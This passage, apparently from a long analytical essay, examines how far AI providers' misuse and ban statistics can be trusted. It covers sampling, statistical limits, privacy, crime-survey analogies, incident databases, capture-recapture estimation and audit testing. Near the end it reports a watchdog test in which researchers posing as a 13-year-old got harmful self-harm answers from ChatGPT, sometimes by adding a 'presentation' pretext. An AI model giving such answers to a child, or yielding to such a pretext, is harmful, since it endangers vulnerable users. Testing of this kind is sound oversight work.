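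All of these samples leave people out. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, OpenAI's programming agent Codex and any conversation with a file attached. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Clio excludes organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to retain. Careful criminals are probably more likely than other people to use temporary chats or opt out of data sharing. If a sample covers 70% of conversations and finds a misuse rate of 0.01%, but the rate in the remaining 30% is 0.05%, the overall rate is 0.022%, more than double the published one.

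Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, as the proxy networks behind the distillation campaigns did. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio on part of the traffic from API access it sells directly. A complete estimate would probably require the cloud companies to draw and label samples by the same rules.

Long agent sessions may be the hardest to label. A programming agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and just one of them may copy a password from a computer the user has no right to access. A grader that looks only at the final answer could miss that call. Labelling every step would help, but each step adds another chance of a false flag. A labeller that wrongly flags one step in 100,000 will wrongly flag about 0.3% of sessions with 300 steps, which is more than the real rate of most kinds of misuse in OpenAI's data.

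The share of sessions that involve misuse is also hard to compare over time, because the length of a session can change. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, and puts average use at 20 hours a week. If people start half as many sessions and let each run twice as long, the share with some misuse can nearly double even though the amount of misuse is the same.

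### Rare and severe misuse

Suppose reviewers find no case of a certain crime in a random sample of n conversations. If the true share is p, the probability of such an empty sample is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million sampled conversations without a single case, the true rate could still be 3 per million. On a service with a billion conversations a day, that would be 3,000 cases a day.

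To lower that limit to ten cases a day, the provider would have to label 300 million conversations. At Clio's 2024 cost, this would come to less than $150,000, which a large AI company can easily afford. Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. A labeller that wrongly flags one conversation in a million would raise 300 false alarms, and someone would have to read them all to establish that the sample contained no real cases. A labeller that misses half the real cases would double the limit to twenty a day.

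Williams and colleagues made a more cautious calculation when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They assumed their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, they could rule out only behaviour that occurred in more than about 29 per million conversations, almost seven times the limit from the rule of three.

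Searching where misuse is likely finds many more cases. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. OpenAI also considers targeted tests better than sampled traffic for rare but severe risks.

But a search like this doesn't by itself produce an overall rate of misuse. If investigators read 10,000 suspicious conversations and find 50 crimes, they learn that 0.5% of the suspicious conversations were criminal, but nothing about the others. The 50 cases support an overall estimate only if every conversation on the service had a known chance of selection, as every pin has in Pinterest's system. Cases found through outside tips don't meet this condition, because nobody can calculate the chance that, for example, WhatsApp will notice a Cambodian fraud network and tip off OpenAI.

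For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling likely cases and then correcting for the bias. This could make it possible to measure much rarer events, provided that the scores used to select the sample are high for those events. If the scoring model gives half the real cases low scores, the estimate will usually be too low, and occasionally far too high when one of those cases happens to be sampled.

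### The privacy objection

One can reasonably object to a company going through people's chatbot conversations to produce a statistic. The conversations are private, unlike pins on Pinterest, and may be about an illness, a bankruptcy or the end of a marriage. Nearly everyone in a random sample has done nothing wrong.

The usual reply to privacy concerns is that software does the labelling and only totals leave the system. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the groups that remained at the end. Outsiders have also tested these protections. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results of three research projects. The team couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source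 project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

Stronger privacy protection makes misuse harder to measure. A higher minimum group size removes the smallest groups, where rare misuse would be. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) also acknowledges that labelling mistakes are hard to catch if nobody may read the conversations. The three outside teams in that programme each studied about 250,000 conversations through the tool. They first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had spoiled them.

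I think publishing a bare rate raises much less of a privacy concern than publishing Clio's written descriptions, since "12 in every 100,000 answers" identifies nobody. The checks that make the rate credible raise more concern, because experts have to read some real conversations to estimate the labeller's errors. Providers could take these conversations from users who have agreed to it, although those users may use the product differently from others.

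Users may also fear that measurement will turn into enforcement. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum group sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. A provider could promise never to punish anyone because of the measurement sample, but it couldn't keep the sample entirely separate from enforcement, because a US company has to report any apparent child abuse material it finds there.

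### Which kinds of misuse a sample could track

Sampling would work well for forbidden sexual content, harassment and hate, because they are fairly common and the text itself usually breaks the rule. At GPT-5.4's rate, a sample of 700,000 answers would contain about 770 with forbidden sexual content, giving a margin of error of about 7%. Comparing two samples of that size could reveal a change of a little over 10%. Each sample would contain only about 86 cases of sexual content involving minors, so a change would have to exceed about 30% to be distinguishable from chance.

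A provider could probably also track spam and bulk romance scams if it samples whole accounts and looks for links between them. For hacking, a sample could track how many people ask for attack code, but not how many of them intend to attack someone else's computer.

Random sampling can provide little more than an upper limit on how often people use AI for biological weapons or state espionage. If a service has a billion conversations a day and the number about building a biological weapon rises from one a day to ten, a random sample of a million conversations from one day would still have a 99% chance of containing none of them.

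## Testing a reported trend against outside evidence

Criminologists were struggling with enforcement counts long before AI companies began publishing them. Police statistics include only the offences that someone reported or an officer noticed, and that the police then recorded. Criminologists call the rest the dark figure of crime. To estimate it, governments ask random samples of people about crimes they experienced over the past year, whether or not they told the police.

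### When police records and victims disagree

In England and Wales, survey estimates of crime and police records have at times moved in opposite directions. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compared them for a set of offences that both cover, such as assault, burglary and car theft, and counted only survey incidents that had come to the attention of the police. The survey estimate fell from 4.1 million in the year to March 2003 to 1.5 million in the year to March 2024. Police records also fell at first, from 3.2 million to 1.7 million by 2014, but then rose until 2019, mainly because police recorded more violent offences. In the year to March 2022, police recorded 2.1 million violent offences, according to ONS, the most in any 12 months since the recording rules changed in 2002.

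The main reason was better record-keeping. Inspectors estimated that in 2014 the police recorded only 67% of the violent offences they knew about and should have recorded. By 2021 they recorded 90%. If victims reported 1,000 assaults in each year, the police would record 670 in 2014 and 900 in 2021, a rise of 34%. Even if reported assaults fell by a fifth, to 800, the police would record 720 in 2021, 7% more than in 2014. When ONS left violence out of the comparison, the two series followed similar paths.

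The survey misses some crime too. In face-to-face interviews for the year to March 2023, it found about 72,000 victims of domestic violence. When people answered similar questions privately on a screen or form, it found 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force. ONS also caps the number of repeat incidents it counts per victim to keep the series steady. Without the cap, the estimate of violent offences in the year to March 2024 would be 2.0 million instead of 1.1 million.

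Francis and Walby, in *Conflicting trends in violent crime*, argue that the survey has always underestimated violence, and that this became visible only when the police improved their records. They point out that the survey excludes some vulnerable groups and that its response rate has dropped to 42%. They accept that better recording explains part of the gap, but think the trend is too uncertain to be confident that violence is falling.

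ONS figures give them some support. After adjustments for domestic violence, capping and child victims, the ratio of police-recorded to surveyed violence doubled from 0.51 in the year to March 2016 to 1.01 in the year to March 2020. An improvement in recording from 67% to 90% would raise the ratio by only about a third. The uncapped estimates are very volatile, so chance may explain some of the remaining rise, but the survey may also have missed more violence over time.

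Researchers could survey people about AI misuse in the same way, asking about faked nude pictures or cloned voices. Such a survey would find many cases that no AI provider detected. It would miss those the victim didn't recognise, which is a bigger problem than in surveys about assault because people can't easily tell whether a model wrote a phishing email.

Fraud and hacking, the crimes most relevant here, are also especially likely to go unreported. The police or the national fraud centre received reports of only 12% of the fraud and computer misuse in the survey, which is why ONS left these offences out of its comparison. If that share rose to 15%, complaints would increase by a quarter without any additional fraud.

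### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from people who believe they are victims of online crime. Its report for 2025 was the first with a separate section on AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in associated losses, which is about 2% of the just over a million total complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

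The FBI told The Register that it identifies these complaints from what people write and the keywords they use, according to Shadow AI Watch. The FBI added that the true number could be higher, because a parent who never suspects that the voice on the phone was a clone won't mention AI. The method can also overcount. Someone who loses money to a fake "AI trading bot" will probably mention AI even if the fraudsters didn't use it. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, so such cases could substantially inflate the total.

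The FBI has no earlier count to compare with this one, and the next will be hard to interpret. Suppose AI plays a part in 200,000 complaints in each of 2025 and 2026, but the share of those victims who mention it rises from 11% to 22% because more people have heard of voice cloning. The FBI's count would double even though AI was involved in no more complaints.

Total fraud losses depend less on what victims know about AI. They rose 26% in 2025, and losses among people aged 60 and over rose about 60%, according to AARP, the American association for older people. These increases are consistent with AI making fraud easier, but they could have many other causes.

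### Breach data that came from Anthropic

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* looks like a good independent check on what AI companies publish about hackers. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches between October 2024 and November 2025. Nearly a hundred organisations, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers, contributed cases.

In 31% of the breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% in the previous edition. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. But breach records normally show how the attacker got in, not whether an AI model helped. Defenders also became slower. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers actively exploit,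 down from 38%, and the median organisation had 50% more of them to fix. Some of the increase in breaches through software flaws would therefore probably have happened without AI.

The part of Verizon's report that deals directly with attackers' use of AI is not independent evidence, because it rests on Anthropic's data. It covers 793 Claude users from March 2025 to February 2026, all of whom Anthropic had already taken action against (Munera, 2026, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Anthropic says that Verizon's report includes some results from Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. The typical attacker sought help with 15 techniques according to Verizon and 16 according to Guru and colleagues, but this agreement does not confirm either figure, because both come from largely the same accounts.

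Press coverage can hide this overlap and make the result less clear. TechTarget mentioned Anthropic's role but wrote that attackers used AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques", when 15 is the median number of techniques per attacker, not the total.

Verizon added a comparison that Anthropic's study lacks by counting how many known malicious programs already used each technique that attackers asked Claude to help with when building malware. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. This is useful evidence that most of these attackers wanted help with familiar methods, but it can't show whether there were more such attackers than a year earlier.

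### Incident databases

Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, gather news reports of harm involving AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count from such a source depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often that use leads to harm.

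In one proposed method, the analyst starts with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. If harm grew faster than exposure, each use has become more dangerous. If the plausible range for either estimate spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer.

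Their own test case shows why that last rule is necessary. They asked how many conversations between US users and chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each describing one conversation, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Nearly all of the 2025 conversations must come from three entries that each describe many people, one of which is based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. If that entry supplies most of the total, as seems likely, then the more than 5,000-fold increase in an outside database came mostly from a company's decision to publish an estimate.

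Entries also depend on what journalists find interesting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found 1,331 incidents involving children, but notes that one product can generate many entries and that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely lead to an event that anyone reports.

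In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to combine several sources into an incident rate, much as road safety experts divide deaths by miles driven. The numerator is an index of incidents built from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's enforcement figures, and the denominator is an index of AI use. Insurers need such a rate to set prices, and Trout works for a company that insures AI systems.

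Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two sources each time, and the rate fell in 44 of those runs. It rose sharply in the run that left out both the news-based database and the lawsuits, where only the companies' enforcement figures remained.

They attribute this partly to gaps in the 2023 data, and better detection may also have contributed. But the 80% fall is not much more trustworthy. Newsrooms and courts can't handle 19 times as many cases within two years, so the rate would have fallen even if AI had caused as much harm per use as before.

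Trout and colleagues also had to remove one item from OpenAI's figures. In 2024 OpenAI decided to drop a feature that let search engines find shared conversations, and deleted the existing links in bulk. These deletions made up over 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. Without them, OpenAI's moderation and child-safety figures together grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the number of messages grew 5.8-fold. With them, the 2024 count of own-initiative actions would have been more than five times as high, and an analyst might have reported that misuse of ChatGPT had collapsed.

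### Misuse that moves elsewhere

One provider's ban counts don't measure misuse of other companies' services or of open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. When people do this, no company sees their conversations, and they have no account to close.

Suppose 10,000 fraudsters use provider A, which then improves its enforcement and drives out 6,000 of them. If 3,000 move to provider B, 2,000 switch to an open-weight model and 1,000 give up, the number of fraudsters at A falls by 60%, but the number using AI falls by only 10%. Provider B's bans will probably rise, and an observer may attribute the increase to B's weak safeguards or its vigilance when the change at A caused it.

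The public evidence on which models offenders choose consists mainly of individual cases. In November 2025, Google's threat analysts described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. People also seem to move between commercial services. OpenAI banned the operator of the influence operation in 2024, and Anthropic exposed the operation in 2025, though this operator may have used both services all along. The campaign against Japan's prime minister also seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

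Offenders still use commercial services, however. The sexualised images that flooded X around New Year 2026 came from Grok, and most of the attackers in Anthropic's study of banned accounts used the company's programming agent. That study can't show what share of all attackers prefer Claude, because Anthropic can ban only its own users.

Unlike a provider's enforcement statistics, outside reports of harm can cover misuse of any company's model. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts count AI-generated child sexual abuse images whichever model produced them, and fraud victims can file complaints without knowing which model wrote the messages. If a provider's bans fall while these reports keep rising, a plausible explanation is that people have moved their misuse to other models. But the reports can rarely establish which model someone used, so they can't confirm this.

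### Estimating hidden operations from two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and checking how many fish in a later catch carry tags. In principle, two providers could use the same method to estimate how many malicious operations neither has found.

Say one provider has found n1 = 200 operations and another n2 = 150, with m = 30 on both lists. The first provider has then found 30 of the second one's 150, or 20%. If it has found 20% of all operations too, its 200 cases imply a total of 1,000. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the general formula, known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

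N ≈ n1 · n2 / m = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Together the providers know of 320 different operations, so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 remain undetected. Chance alone gives the estimated total a margin of error of roughly 300 either way.

Suppose the providers share leads, as WhatsApp did with OpenAI, and the overlap grows to 60. The formula then gives 500 operations, of which 210 are hidden. The estimate has halved only because the companies started to cooperate, but anyone who compared it with the earlier one would conclude that misuse had halved.

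AI misuse violates all three assumptions that *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) sets out for the capture-recapture method: the lists must be independent, the population must stay the same during the study, and every member must have the same chance of ending up on a list.

Shared leads mean the providers' lists are not independent. They make the lists overlap too much, so the estimate of the total number of operations is too low. Specialisation also breaks independence, but it makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high, because an operation that uses only ChatGPT can never appear on Anthropic's list. The population also changes constantly as operations start, quit and return under new names.

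Unequal chances of capture may be the largest source of error. Imagine 1,000 operations that all use both providers. Each provider independently catches 70% of the 200 careless ones and 5% of the 800 careful ones. Both lists then contain 180 operations, and about 100 appear on both. The capture-recapture formula (180 × 180 / 100) gives 324, less than a third of the true number, because the overlap consists almost entirely of careless operations. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017) raises the same objection to estimates from police arrests, which are seldom a random sample of a hidden population.

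More lists allow statisticians to model some of these dependencies, but the estimate can then depend on which model they choose. The British government used six lists to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. Silverman, the statistician who produced the estimate, later found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different estimates, and that another method of choosing a model might select one of them. *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) criticised the method, and *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended it. Estimates from different methods and data now range from 10,000 to 136,000, according to Rights Lab's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Methods Scoping Review*.

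AI providers are in a worse position than the British government was. They use different names for the same operations and publish only selected cases, so an outsider can't reliably count the overlap. Each missed match inflates the estimate.

### Testing detection directly

Auditors can avoid most of these assumptions by breaking the rules on purpose and seeing how often the provider notices. For example, an auditor could open 200 accounts and have each carry out a scripted romance scam against a fictional victim. If the provider bans 120 of them within a month, its detection rate for that kind of scam is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Repeating the test every six months would reveal changes in detection. If the rate rose from 40% to 60%, bans for such scams would grow by half even if the number of scammers stayed the same.

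The planted accounts have to resemble real ones in their payment methods, connections and habits, and the provider's moderators mustn't know which they are. The scripts they follow also become dated as real scammers change their methods. An auditor can't test every violation directly, because even auditors may not upload real child abuse material. The auditor could instead upload a harmless file and have the provider add its fingerprint to the list of known material, but this would test only the fingerprint matching.

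An outside audit can also start from the provider's records. Inspectors of the English and Welsh police did this when they checked how many known offences had entered the crime figures. Their work gave ONS much of its reason to attribute the rise in violence figures to record-keeping. Auditors of an AI provider could likewise check whether staff correctly handled a random sample of flagged and banned accounts, though, like the inspectors, they would learn nothing about cases that nobody had noticed.

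*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is an example of outside testing, though of a different part of the system. In September 2025 its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. Sometimes they got an answer only after adding that they needed it for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. Within two weeks they received one reply, which didn't identify the report it concerned.

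The test is good evidence that OpenAI handled this user's reports badly, but it doesn't show that OpenAI detects only 5% of misuse. OpenAI may have read all 20 reports and answered one, and the reports were about ChatGPT's answers rather than another person's misuse. They also came from one account and two conversations within a day, so OpenAI's staff may have treated them as a single case. A stronger test would spread reports over many accounts, countries and subjects, and check whether OpenAI replied to each one and what it did about it.

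### Disclosures that would make counts usable

Five disclosures would resolve most of the ambiguity in a ban count. EU law already requires parts of some of them.

| Disclosure | What it would help to separate | Who requires or proposes something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Active accounts for the same products and months | More users from more misuse per user | The DSA requires EU user numbers from platforms and search engines. Mengesha and colleagues propose separate estimates of exposure and harm. |
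| Bans by reason | Fraud from regional or age restrictions | The DSA requires a breakdown by type of violation. Pfefferkorn proposed separate categories for AI-related child-safety reports. |
| Dates of changes to detectors | Sudden jumps in detection from sudden jumps in misuse | The DSA's reporting duties don't include it. |
| Results of an old detector on new data | Better detection from more misuse | The DSA's reporting duties don't include it. Pinterest does something similar when it relabels old samples. |
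| Audited error rates | Rightful bans from mistaken ones, and detected misuse from undetected | The DSA requires companies to state the accuracy of automated moderation, and very large services to undergo independent audits. |

The DSA's requirements apply only in the EU, so they would not explain Anthropic's worldwide total of 11.4 million bans. Laws written specifically for AI would not explain it either. As Mengesha and colleagues describe these laws, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a handful of leading developers to report incidents, but only those involving catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports.

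Trout and colleagues want the US to require public disclosure of severe AI incidents, as it does for serious cyber incidents at listed companies. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Both would improve the evidence on harm but add little to the evidence on ordinary bans.

Of these disclosures, the results of rerunning an old detector would probably best explain a trend. If Anthropic's detectors from late 2025 would have caught 5 million of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in early 2026, the like-for-like increase would be 3.4-fold instead of 7.9-fold. That is slightly less than the 3.7-fold growth in visits to Claude's website. The 5 million is invented, but Anthropic could calculate the real number if it has kept the old detectors and the data.

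### How far to update on a rise in bans

A forecaster considers it equally likely that misuse per user grew and that it didn't. The provider then reports more bans than last time. The forecaster thinks a rise had a 90% chance if misuse per user grew, and a 70% chance if it didn't, because the user base and detection tend to grow anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability that misuse per user grew is now

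0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

The report changes the forecaster's estimate by only six percentage points. Under the same assumptions, a count that didn't rise would be much more informative because it would be more surprising. The table adds a third piece of evidence, an old detector that finds more misuse per user than before. Its likelihoods are also hypothetical.

| Evidence | Chance if misuse per user grew | Chance if it didn't | Probability of growth afterwards, from 50% |
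|---|---|---|---|
| Bans rose | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Bans didn't rise | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| An old detector finds more per user | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The size of the rise matters only if a rise that large is more likely under one explanation than the other. An eightfold jump should hardly change the forecast if a new detector or a large proxy network could produce it as easily as a wave of new misusers could.

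A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence several times. Three independent signals as weak as the rise in bans would together move the forecaster from 50% to 68%. But if the other two signals are a newspaper article about the bans and a security report based on the same provider's data, the estimate should still be about 56%.

Predicting the published number is a separate and often easier task. Under the same assumptions, the forecaster should have put the probability of a rise at 80%, halfway between 70% and 90%. Knowing for certain that misuse per user had grown would have raised this only to 90%. The forecaster should therefore spend more time on sign-ups, new detectors and the publisher's definitions than on criminals' behavior. The exact date the question is settled also matters, because NCMEC put its 2025 total for AI-related reports at 1.5 million in March 2026 and at 400,000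 in August.

Anthropic's count for the second half of 2026 is due in early 2027 if the company keeps to its schedule. Claude's website had nearly 50% more monthly visits over the summer than it averaged in the first half of the year, and the new count will be the first to reflect Anthropic's latest expansion of its detection. The extra traffic and wider detection make a figure above 11.4 million likely, unless the large networks of fake accounts have disappeared. A forecaster could be 80% confident of a new record without knowing whether the average user has become more likely to misuse Claude.
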